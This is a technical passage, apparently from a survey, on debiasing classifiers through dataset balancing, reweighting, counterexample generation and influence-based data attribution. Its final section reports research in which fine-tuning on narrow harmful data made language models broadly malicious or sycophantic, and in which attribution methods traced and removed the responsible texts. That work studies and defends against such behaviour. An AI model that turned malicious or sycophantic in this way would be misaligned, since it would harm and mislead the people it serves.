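Balancing worked well in the simple case, where a probe could no longer recover the noise colour from the network's activations. In the third row, a green cross in one corner was also correlated with the label. Balancing the noise colour did not remove this correlation, so the network could still use the cross.

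In the last row, the noise was red only when the label and the concept were both 0, and blue otherwise. Balancing made the label independent of the concept, but not of the colour the network saw. Every red training image still belonged to class 0, which explains why the network failed completely on one group at test time. Something similar could happen with real images if, for example, an animal's fur colour depended on both its species and its surroundings.

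Balancing can even create a correlation. Schrouff and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether readers would find a product review helpful, after adding an artificial marker to the text. The review's content helps determine the label. If helpful reviews with one marker are too common, deleting some of them also removes the content that made them helpful, so content and marker become related even if they weren't before. In this test, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, but average accuracy on data without the correlation was only 58%.

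On real data, it is hard to know which of these problems is present. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced hair colour and gender in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 31% to 67%, still well below the average of 84%. Further tests suggested that another attribute was interfering, but they found no obvious candidate. *When More is Less* (2023) combined medical data from two hospitals and balanced how common the disease was in each. This often, but not always, improved worst-group accuracy. Balancing helped more consistently when the training sets being compared were the same size, so lost data was part of the problem.

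To identify concepts that a good classifier shouldn't ignore, Joshi and colleagues ask whether changing the concept would change the correct label. Replacing the director's name in a film review usually wouldn't, but removing the word "not" often would. Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that such a word can still be uninformative on its own. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "not" has no correlation with the label, but a classifier that ignored it would misread "not good".

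Balancing affects these two types of concept differently. After Joshi and colleagues balanced their MultiNLI data by deleting examples, "!!" became much harder to extract from the model's activations, while word overlap was as easy to extract as before. This matters for the negation words in MultiNLI, which often help determine the label. The aim there is to stop the classifier from predicting "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears. Accuracy may still differ between sentences with and without negation because they can be hard for different reasons, so Bias@C need not reach zero.

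### Several concepts at once

Deleting examples to remove one concept's correlation with the label can make another concept correlated with it. Suppose 3,000 of the reviews mention service and half of those are positive, so service has no correlation with the label. If half of the positive food reviews also mention service, deleting 1,667 positive food reviews at random removes about 833 positive service reviews. Only 31% of the remaining service reviews are then positive, compared with 43% of the reviews that don't mention service.

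Balancing every combination of concepts would prevent this, but the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no concept. Ten concepts and two labels make 2,048 groups, which leaves fewer than five reviews per group on average in a dataset of 10,000. Data can run short with far fewer concepts. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* uses chest X-rays labelled for disease, sex and pacemakers. Only 4,862 images had pacemaker labels, and balancing disease and sex reduced them to 3,225. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) lists an image dataset with six classes and six attributes whose smallest group has 6 images. Cutting all 36 groups to that size would leave 216 of about 9,300 images.

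If no negative review mentioned food, that group would be empty (n₁₀ = 0) and the formula would call for deleting every food review. The data also couldn't show whether food was spurious. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a training set in which every cat is on a bed, so the images can't show whether the cat or the bed defines the class.

One way to delete fewer examples is to balance each concept against the label separately, but choose all the deletions together. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with an algorithm that gives every example a probability of being kept, so that no concept has more than a small correlation with any label. Using it to separate gender from occupation in image-caption pairs removed only about 10% of the data. When related concepts such as "computer" and "briefcase" were added, the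 trained models associated gender with occupation more strongly, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once.

Balancing concepts separately also leaves their combinations untouched. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
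| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word is informative. A model can still memorise that "very good" means positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words would remove this shortcut, but the model has only these pairs to learn from, so balancing taken far enough leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the useful ones. They also doubt that this would be desirable, since people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out.

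Their argument is strongest against trying to remove every correlation, and they accept that balancing can remove some and improve generalisation. Eisenstein agrees that a dataset with no informative words is almost impossible to obtain, but proposes the narrower goal of using knowledge of the task to pick out correlations with concepts that shouldn't affect the label, such as an actor's name in a film review. The word "not" wouldn't qualify, because it should affect the label. For concepts like "not", Joshi and colleagues think that balancing may not be enough, and that models need more examples of the rare combinations, such as positive reviews with a double negation.

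## Deleting compared with reweighting and with adding counterexamples

Deleting 1,667 positive food reviews and reweighting all 10,000 reviews both make "mentions food" uninformative about the label. But networks trained on these two versions of the data can still rely on the concept to very different degrees, especially if they are large enough to fit every training example.

### Why a large network can ignore the weights

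A weight has no effect on an example whose loss is already zero. A small network can't fit every review, so a weight of 5 on the negative food reviews pushes it to avoid mistakes on them. A large network can use the concept for most reviews, memorise the exceptions and bring every loss close to zero, whatever the weights are. Deleting examples means the network no longer has to fit them, so a different solution may become the easiest one.

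In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that reweighting worked less well for the worst group when networks were large enough to fit every training image. They trained networks of different widths to classify hair colour in CelebA, giving every group the same total weight. The narrowest network had a worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy) of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model that fitted every training image.

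Sagawa and colleagues then subsampled the data until all four groups were the same size, which kept only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. After subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones. On CelebA, the error was 15.1% for a large subsampled network and 25.6% for the small reweighted one. Those two networks also differ in size, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of subsampling alone. Between large subsampled and large reweighted networks, the gap is about 45 points. But they also found that large reweighted models did better with stronger *regularisation*, which limits how closely a network fits its training data.

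They explain the difference by how much each solution has to memorise. Suppose that in 10% of the Waterbirds images the bird is too blurred or hidden to give the label (the 10% is invented). A network that goes by the background must memorise the images that break the correlation, and a network that goes by the bird must memorise the unclear ones:

| Training set | To memorise when using the background | To memorise when using the bird |
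|---|---|---|
| All 4,795 images | 240 | about 480 |
| 224 images in four equal groups | 112 | about 22 |

A classifier that uses the background has to memorise less than one that uses the bird on the full dataset, but more on the subsampled one. Reweighting doesn't change the first row. By this count, the groups wouldn't have to be equal in size. If only majority images are deleted, using the bird takes less memorising than using the background once fewer than 2,400 images remain.

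Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. The penalty for relying on the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the penalty for relying on a noisy core feature grows with the size of the dataset. They assume the two features are equally easy to learn. If the bird is harder to learn than the background, as research on simplicity bias suggests, debiasing may require deleting more examples.

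For linear classifiers, it is also possible to calculate how the weights lose their effect. Let mᵢ be example i's margin, its distance on the correct side of the boundary, and let s be the overall size of the classifier's coefficients. With the usual logistic loss, an example's loss is close to e^(−s·mᵢ) when s is large. Multiplying it by a weight wᵢ gives

wᵢ · e^(−s·mᵢ) = e^(−s·(mᵢ − ln(wᵢ)/s))

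The weight therefore acts like moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(wᵢ)/s. For a weight of 5, this is 0.16 when s = 10 and 0.0016 when s = 1,000. Once the classifier separates all the training examples, raising s always lowers the loss, so s keeps growing and the effect of the weight fades. In the limit, weighted and unweighted training reach the same *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training examples, whereas deleting some of those examples can move the boundary.

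Real training may stop well short of that limit. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained networks in the standard way and then refitted only the last layer, a linear classifier. After ten times the usual number of steps, that layer still hadn't reached the maximum-margin boundary. The theory shows why reweighting can fail, but not how much effect it will have in a given training run.

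### Why a larger group moves the boundary

Even when the boundary depends only on the nearest examples, the size of a group matters, because a bigger group usually contains more extreme examples, and those set the boundary. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* using extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

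Their simplest case has two classes of different sizes, and each example is described by a single number. Suppose there are 10,000 majority examples and 100 minority examples, drawn from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred on −4 and 4 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest majority example and the lowest minority example.

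- Among 10,000 Gaussian values, the most extreme in one direction is typically about 3.72 standard deviations from the centre. The highest majority example is therefore near −0.28.
- Among 100 values, it is typically about 2.33 standard deviations away, so the lowest minority example is near 1.67.
- The boundary falls near 0.70, although 0 would treat the two classes equally.

At 0.70, the classifier gets about 1 in 2,100 new minority examples wrong. At 0, it would get 1 in 32,000 wrong. If someone deletes 9,900 majority examples at random, the highest one left is typically near −1.67, and the boundary moves back to about 0. In general, for groups of p and m examples, the shift is roughly

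(U(p) − U(m)) / 2

where U(n) is the value that one draw in n exceeds.

This works because a Gaussian distribution has no upper limit, so a larger sample keeps reaching further out. A uniform distribution has a hard edge. With the same standard deviation, it ends 1.73 from its centre, and U is 1.73 for 10,000 draws and 1.70 for 100. The boundary shifts by less than 0.02, so there is almost nothing for deletion to correct, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling makes no difference in such cases. (Their abstract attributes the benefit to "heavy tails", but the proofs also cover the Gaussian, which statisticians class as light-tailed.)

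The same reasoning applies when the classes are equal in size but the groups within them aren't, except that the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Among thousands of waterbirds on water, a few will look a lot like landbirds. A linear classifier can classify these correctly by giving the background more weight, but this lowers its accuracy on waterbirds on land.

In the Gaussian example, most of the benefit of deletion comes late. Deleting the first 5,000 of the 10,000 majority examples lowers U only from 3.72 to 3.54, which moves the boundary by 0.09 out of the 0.70 needed. Anyone who stopped there might wrongly conclude that deletion doesn't work.

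It isn't clear how far the argument applies to real networks. Hill and colleagues compared each group's smallest margin with its test accuracy after refitting the last layer. The correlation was about 0.28 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA. It was close to zero on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the spurious concept is the mention of an identity such as religion or race. Evidently, a few extreme examples don't determine group accuracy on their own.

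### Comparisons on tuned networks

Reweighting does much better when researchers tune the training carefully. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with five runs of each. They also tested group DRO, a method that keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. The last column below gives the drop in the average when they allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping:

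| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average worst-group accuracy | Drop with little regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12 points |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

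With good settings, subsampling and reweighting performed almost equally well. Subsampling depended far less on the settings, as the theory suggests, and took a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for reweighting. This matters for a removal curve, which requires a new model at every point. The tuning relied on validation examples with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, subsampling lost 10.4 points and reweighting lost 17.2.

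Deleting and reweighting may also perform similarly because reweighting with early stopping is partly a form of subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues reweighted by drawing minority examples more often. If training stops early, the network has seen every minority example many times but has never seen some of the majority examples. They estimate that their best reweighted model on CelebA had seen only 44% of the majority examples.

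MultiNLI is the exception. Group DRO beat subsampling there by 9 points, and subsampling beat standard training by barely 1. Only about 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so the spurious concept can't help with most of the data. Making all six groups the same size still means keeping only about 9,100 of the 206,000 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the loss of data cancels out the gain from removing a mild correlation.

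LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of longer training in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They balanced the classes rather than the groups, which requires no concept labels. With reweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose at first but later collapsed to about the level of unbalanced training, probably because the network sees the few blond men, for instance, so often that it memorises them. Deleting examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, because it also removed rare landbirds on water.

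LaBonte and colleagues compromised by deleting part of the larger class and correcting the remaining imbalance by sampling. This gave the best results on Waterbirds, after deletion to a ratio of 2:1, and on CivilComments, at 3:1. On CelebA, deleting until the classes were balanced was better. They also found that larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the balancing suited the dataset, so the 2020 result doesn't mean that large networks are bad for minority groups in general.

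These comparisons change the balance of the groups and the amount of data at the same time. Hill and colleagues separated the two by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 while keeping the total fixed. Refitting the last layer helped substantially only when the refitting data were better balanced than the original training data. This supports balance as the main reason deletion works, and it suggests that pruning a modest held-out set and refitting one layer could achieve the same effect with less compute. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1:1, so equal groups are not always the best target. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 study that also found that balance helped, with pretrained models much more robust after fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset than on a large imbalanced one.

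Reweighting has an advantage when the group labels come from an unreliable detector. Kumar used the perturbation test to find minority images in Waterbirds and then sampled them more often during training. The test flagged about twice as many images as it should have, but worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Giving an ordinary image extra weight by mistake does little harm, whereas deleting it removes whatever the model could have learned from it. The result comes from one dataset and a single run.

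Weights can also differ within a group, which makes reweighting a gradual version of ranked deletion. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each example by how well it matches a reference distribution. Majority images with typical backgrounds get low weights, while those with backgrounds that are hard to class as land or water keep fairly high weights. Group subsampling would delete both kinds at the same rate. The reweighting method had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA among methods that use group labels only for validation.

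### Adding counterexamples to text

A language model can write the negative food reviews that the dataset lacks. In the example with 10,000 reviews, adding 1,600 negative food reviews would equalise the labels within the concept, as would deleting 1,600 positive ones, but adding would leave 3,600 food reviews and deleting only 400. Making the label independent of the concept would take 2,500 additions or 1,667 deletions.

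Zhou and colleagues tested both approaches on DistilBERT. To make a counterexample, they took a text that had the required label but not the concept, and asked GPT-3.5 to insert the concept without changing the sentiment. A disappointed review of a zoo, for example, gained a sentence about a small café with little choice of food. They balanced one concept at a time, for eight concepts whose Bias@C had been above 1 point:

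| Concept | Original data | After deleting | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (shoe reviews) | 2.11 | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Colour (shoe reviews) | 1.38 | 2.54 | 2.06 |
| Style (shoe reviews) | 11.56 | 9.79 | 9.16 |
| Acting (film reviews) | 3.70 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Comedy (film reviews) | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Music (film reviews) | 12.07 | 7.71 | 4.05 |
| Food (Yelp reviews) | 3.42 | −0.88 | 2.86 |
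| Service (Yelp reviews) | 2.44 | 1.57 | 0.39 |

Deletion reduced the reported mean absolute Bias@C from 4.90 to 3.43 points, although the deletion column averages 3.39, and adding counterexamples reduced it to 2.74. Adding counterexamples did better for seven of the eight concepts, and deletion did better for "food". Most of the bias for "style" remained after either method.

They also report that deletion lowered accuracy in 4 of 8 cases on texts with the concept and in 5 of 8 on texts without it, and attribute this to the loss of data. However, most of these drops were under 1 point, and average accuracy over the eight concepts rose slightly, from 79.2% to 79.4% on texts with the concept and from 78.9% to 79.0% on texts without it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that deletion generally lowers accuracy. Adding counterexamples raised accuracy on texts with the concept to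 80.4%.

Some of the remaining bias probably does not come from label counts. "Size" in the shoe reviews and "service" in the Yelp reviews appear mostly in negative texts. A model that had learned this association would have a negative Bias@C, but both values started above 2. As with negation in MultiNLI, some of these texts may be harder to classify than others, and balancing the labels may even remove a bias that was partly offsetting this effect.

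Generated texts could also introduce a new spurious concept. After 1,600 additions to the invented reviews, 89% of the negative food reviews would come from the language model. If its sentences had a recognisable style, a classifier could learn to predict "negative" from that style. Adding generated positive reviews too could prevent this.

### Adding counterexamples to images

For images, Wu and colleagues developed a method called DISC, which chooses the concepts as well as adding them. It starts with a bank of 224 named concepts, each with 200 images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and then works as follows:

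1. Cluster the training images within each class, and combine clusters from different classes into several subsets.
2. Compute a concept activation vector for each concept, and measure how strongly each subset would push the classifier to associate the concept with a class. If this varies a lot between subsets, treat the concept as spurious.
3. Blend images of the spurious concepts into training images from the other classes, without changing their labels. If beds go with cats, dogs get beds.
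4. Update the classifier and return to step 2, because it may have started to use a different concept.

On MetaShift, where cats appear with beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% under standard training to 73.5%. The best competing method reached 66.0%. A variant that downweighted images with suspected concepts instead of blending in new images did worse, so the added images contributed to the gain.

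DISC also had the highest AUROC on a skin-cancer dataset with several spurious concepts, 55.1% against 45.5% for the next-best method. But random guessing would score 50%, so even the best classifier was of little use.

On Waterbirds, DISC had lower worst-group accuracy than group DRO (88.7% against 90.6%), even though Wu and colleagues also gave the minority groups extra weight. They suspect that the concept images didn't match the dataset's backgrounds closely enough. The concept bank doesn't need an exact match for everything. It had no concept for rulers, but "stripes" stood in for them in the skin photographs. Removing "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 0.9 points. The image generator may also have biases, which blending would pass on to the training data.

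Blended images look unnatural. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, repaint part of a real photograph instead. They select images that are easy for a standard classifier, since these mostly belong to the majority groups. A segmentation model outlines the animal, and a diffusion model generates an animal of the other class in its place, for example turning a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in the same forest.

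The method discards an image if the standard classifier still recognises the old class too strongly, or if the repainted area contributes too little to the new class. On Waterbirds, it discarded 924 of 2,412 images. On MetaShift, it discarded three quarters of the dogs repainted as cats, often because the dog in the original photograph was tiny or missing.

The closest comparison with deletion is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which, despite its name, subsamples a held-out set to equal groups and refits the last layer:

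| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 96.0% | 67.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 91.3% | 72.8% |
| Repainted images | 93.0% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% |

Repainting clearly beat the other methods only on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, it tied with DFR, a much simpler method, and its score depended on how many images Yazdan Parast and colleagues used to teach the diffusion model what each class looks like. They got 93.0% with 30 images, but between 89.9% and 90.5% with 10, 20 or 40. However, DFR needs group labels for the examples it trains on, whereas repainting uses them mainly to choose settings.

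Adding examples can go wrong, as it did on CelebA. The segmentation model had trouble finding the hair of people who were bald or wearing hats. The selection rule also failed, because non-blond faces are split almost evenly between men and women and how easy a face is to classify is a poor guide to its group. Of the 12,000 non-blond faces selected for repainting, 5,125 were women. Turning their hair blond produces more blond women, the group that created the correlation. Yazdan Parast and colleagues suggest using group labels to select the images for this dataset.

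## Ranking examples by their estimated effect on the bias

Group subsampling picks images to delete at random, so in Waterbirds it is as likely to delete an image of a gull that fills the frame as one of a half-hidden duck on a lake. A concept score doesn't reliably separate the two images either, because both contain water. They differ in their effect on the trained model, which an *attribution score* estimates for each training example.

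### From leaving one example out to influence functions

The definition describes an experiment. Train one classifier on the whole training set S and another on S without example zᵢ, then compare their outputs on a validation image z:

τ(z)ᵢ = f(z; θ(S)) − f(z; θ(S without zᵢ))

Here θ(S) is the parameters learned from S, and f is the output of interest. For f, Jain and colleagues use log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the correct label of z. A positive score means zᵢ helps the model with z, and a negative score means it hurts. On Waterbirds, the full experiment would take 4,795 retrainings, and even two networks trained on identical data differ by chance.

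*Influence functions* replace the retraining with calculus. Koh and Liang brought them from robust statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The derivation has five steps:

1. Instead of removing zᵢ, change its weight by a small amount ε. The parameters θ now minimise (1/n) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ), where L is the loss and n the number of training examples. Removing zᵢ corresponds to ε = −1/n.
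2. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. (The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter.)
3. Differentiate that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0. This gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.
4. Solve for the shift in the parameters: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ).
5. Multiply by −1/n, because we are removing the example, and by the gradient of the quantity we care about, φ:

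effect of removing zᵢ on φ ≈ (1/n) · ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

In most recent work, φ is the loss on one test example (*Under the Influence*, 2026), but it can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, including a measure of bias.

A one-parameter model shows how good the approximation is. If we fit a number θ to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by least squares, with loss ½(θ − x)², the best θ is the mean, 4. H is 1, and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes θ by −6/5 = −1.2. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four values is 2.5. The formula underestimates the change because it still divides by five when only four values are left. With thousands of examples, this error is negligible for a single removal.

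For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. Changes are harder to predict for large networks, because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) recounts the criticism that the approximation gets worse as networks get deeper and wider. It adopts two fixes from earlier work. The first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that is better behaved. The second compares the predictions with a form of retraining that keeps the new model close to the old one, instead of with full retraining. This makes the scores look more accurate partly because the result is easier to predict, but someone who deletes data and retrains from scratch needs to predict the result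 of full retraining.

### TRAK

*TRAK* (2023) makes the calculation affordable for large networks by treating the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are its own gradients. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the full training set.
2. For each example z, compute the gradient of f with respect to all the parameters, and multiply it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, g(z).
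3. Compute the score

   τ(z)ᵢ = g(z)ᵀ · (Σⱼ g(zⱼ) g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ · g(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

   where the sum runs over all training examples and pᵢ is the model's confidence in the correct label of zᵢ.
4. Repeat with newly trained models and average the scores. Jain and colleagues used 100 rounds.

The score is large when the gradients for z and zᵢ point in similar directions. The matrix in the middle gives less weight to directions that many training examples share. The last factor shrinks the score of any example that the model already fits with confidence, so an example with pᵢ = 0.99 keeps only 1% of the score it would otherwise have. The method works only with differentiable models, and its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits.

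### Data Debiasing with Datamodels

Jain and colleagues turned these scores into a deletion method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M). It needs group labels for a validation set but not for the training set.

1. Compute τ(z)ᵢ for every validation example z and every training example zᵢ.
2. Average the scores within each validation group *g*. The result, τ(g)ᵢ, estimates how much training example i helps that group.
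3. Measure the original classifier's average loss on each group, ℓ_g.
4. Combine the groups into one *alignment score*, giving more weight to those with a higher loss:

   Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(β ℓ_g) · τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(β ℓ_g)

5. Delete every training example with Aᵢ below zero, and retrain.

The constant β sets how strongly the weighting favours the worst groups. At β = 0 all groups count equally. As β grows, the score comes to depend on the worst group alone, so a large β is a poor choice if the classifier fails on several groups. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 and didn't tune it.

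This invented example has two groups and three training images. The classifier's loss is 0.1 on waterbirds on water and 1.2 on waterbirds on land. Since exp(0.1) = 1.11 and exp(1.2) = 3.32, the two groups' weights are 1.11/4.43 = 0.25 and 3.32/4.43 = 0.75.

| Training image | Effect on waterbirds on water | Effect on waterbirds on land | Aᵢ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull filling the frame, on a lake | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | keep |
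| Half-hidden duck on a lake | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.15 | delete |
| Duck on grass | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.58 | keep |

For the half-hidden duck, Aᵢ = 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × (−0.40) = −0.15. With equal weights, it would have scored +0.10 and stayed in the training set. The gull is in the same majority group, but the model learns something about waterbirds from it that also holds on land.

Jain and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on the four benchmark tasks. The figures are worst-group accuracies, and DFR is the method that refits the last layer on balanced held-out data:

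| Method | Group labels used | CelebA age | CelebA hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| D3M without group labels | none | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| DFR | validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Group subsampling | training, validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
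| Group reweighting | training, validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | training, validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

D3M beat subsampling on all four tasks, although subsampling used the training group labels. The gap is widest on MultiNLI and CelebA age, where balancing the groups discards the most useful data. On CelebA age, D3M needed about 10,000 deletions, compared with 30,000 for balancing. Accuracy on that task, averaged over the four groups, was 77.6% with subsampling and 78.0% with standard training.

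Waterbirds is the one task where D3M did worse than a method with the same group labels. Jain and colleagues point out that the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set only 56. DFR trains on the validation images, so it learns from more than twice as many examples of the worst group as D3M, which ranks the training images and can't add new ones.

The Waterbirds baselines also look weak. Group DRO scored about 15 points lower in this study than in the tuned comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. Plain subsampling in that comparison did slightly better than D3M did in this study, so D3M's 1.7-point lead over subsampling on Waterbirds is hard to interpret. The MultiNLI baselines agree much better between the two studies, and D3M leads subsampling by about 8 points on that dataset.

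### Finding the groups from the scores

AUTO-D3M, the version without group labels, assumes that predictions for a group on which the model fails depend on different training examples than predictions for the rest. For each class, it finds the direction in which the validation examples' score vectors τ(z) vary most, the first principal component. A cut-off along this direction splits the examples into two groups. Jain and colleagues placed the cut-off so that the worse-performing group held 35% of the class, then ran D3M on these groups.

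This worked as well as real group labels on CelebA age but scored 6 points lower on hair colour and on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, a person had to look through the components and choose the one that separated sentences with negation from those without, so that result did depend on knowing the concept.

They also tried it on ImageNet, where nobody had defined the groups. The main component split photographs of tench, a fish, by whether a person was in the picture, and photographs of cauliflower by whether it was cooked. Deleting examples based on these splits raised worst-group accuracy in the targeted classes without much effect on overall accuracy. But each class has only 50 test images, so the smaller group in a class may contain very few.

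### What the lowest-scoring examples looked like

Jain and colleagues used CelebA's many facial attributes besides age and gender to see what kinds of faces got negative scores. Average scores were lowest for combinations such as "young" with "gray hair" and "old" with "5 o'clock shadow" or "bushy eyebrows". They looked at the pictures and found that many had labelling errors.

These labelling errors complicate the explanation of D3M's success. An old man labelled "young" harms the classifier whatever it has learned about gender, so deleting that example is data cleaning. Some of the errors may not have mattered, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey, because the age classifier never saw the hair annotations. The D3M paper doesn't measure how much of the gain came from removing wrong age labels and how much from removing confounded examples.

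Deleting every image in the five lowest-scoring combinations raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, well below the 75.6% from ranking individual images. The advantage of the simpler rule is that a person can read it and object to it. For example, someone might reasonably refuse to delete every image of a young person with grey hair from a dataset about age.

### Attributing a concept to the training data

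Scores based on one test output can depend too heavily on its surface details. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on extreme opinions and asked it how to approach getting revenge. Its violent answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. The goal was to find the texts that had made the model malicious, but ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training texts on legal terms and tax relief.

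Their method, *Concept Influence*, sets φ to a concept score, **v** · **a**(x), where **v** is the concept vector for one layer and **a**(x) the activations there for input x. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means the training example strengthens the concept, and leaving out the constant 1/n, the score is

I(zᵢ) = −∇(**v** · **a**(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

This is as slow to compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues show that a chain of simplifications turns it into something much cheaper:

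1. Write both gradients in terms of the activations. Let J(x) be the matrix that says how the activations for x change with each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient on the left is J(x)ᵀ**v**, and the one on the right is J(zᵢ)ᵀ∇ₐL, where ∇ₐL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
2. Replace H with the identity matrix. The score becomes −**v**ᵀ J(x) J(zᵢ)ᵀ ∇ₐL.
3. Replace J(x) J(zᵢ)ᵀ with the identity matrix too. This leaves −**v** · ∇ₐL.
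4. The direction −∇ₐL is the one in which the activations should move to reduce the loss. Approximate it by the activations for the training answer y minus those for the model's own answer y′. The result is the *projection difference*, **v** · [**a**(x, y) − **a**(x, y′)].
5. Drop the model's own answer, which takes time to generate. The result is the *vector filter*, **v** · **a**(x, y).

The last expression is a probe's concept score, so ranking texts by concept score is a very rough attribution method. Step 3 discards the most information because it drops the product J(x) J(zᵢ)ᵀ, which measures whether the test input and the training example depend on the same parameters. Without that product, the score doesn't reflect whether learning from one will affect the other. Step 5 removes the comparison with what the model already does, so a text can score highly even if the model would learn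 nothing new from it.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful. The harmful half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or school mathematics with mistakes, depending on the dataset. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general. After deleting the highest-ranked texts and retraining, they had another language model rate the retrained model's answers for "evil" or sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100.

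Removing the top-ranked texts substantially reduced the ratings. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for "evil" in Qwen, but projection difference did better for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. Training only on the top 10–20% of texts could produce higher ratings than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the "evil" rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on a selected subset.

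The cheap scores save a lot of time. These are the times for 1,000 training texts, excluding the preparation of the inverse Hessian:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The vector filter and projection difference worked well when the harmful texts resembled the behaviour under test, as bad medical advice resembles malice. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than the influence-based methods. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, so its activations are far from the "evil" direction, but training on it can still move the model in that direction.

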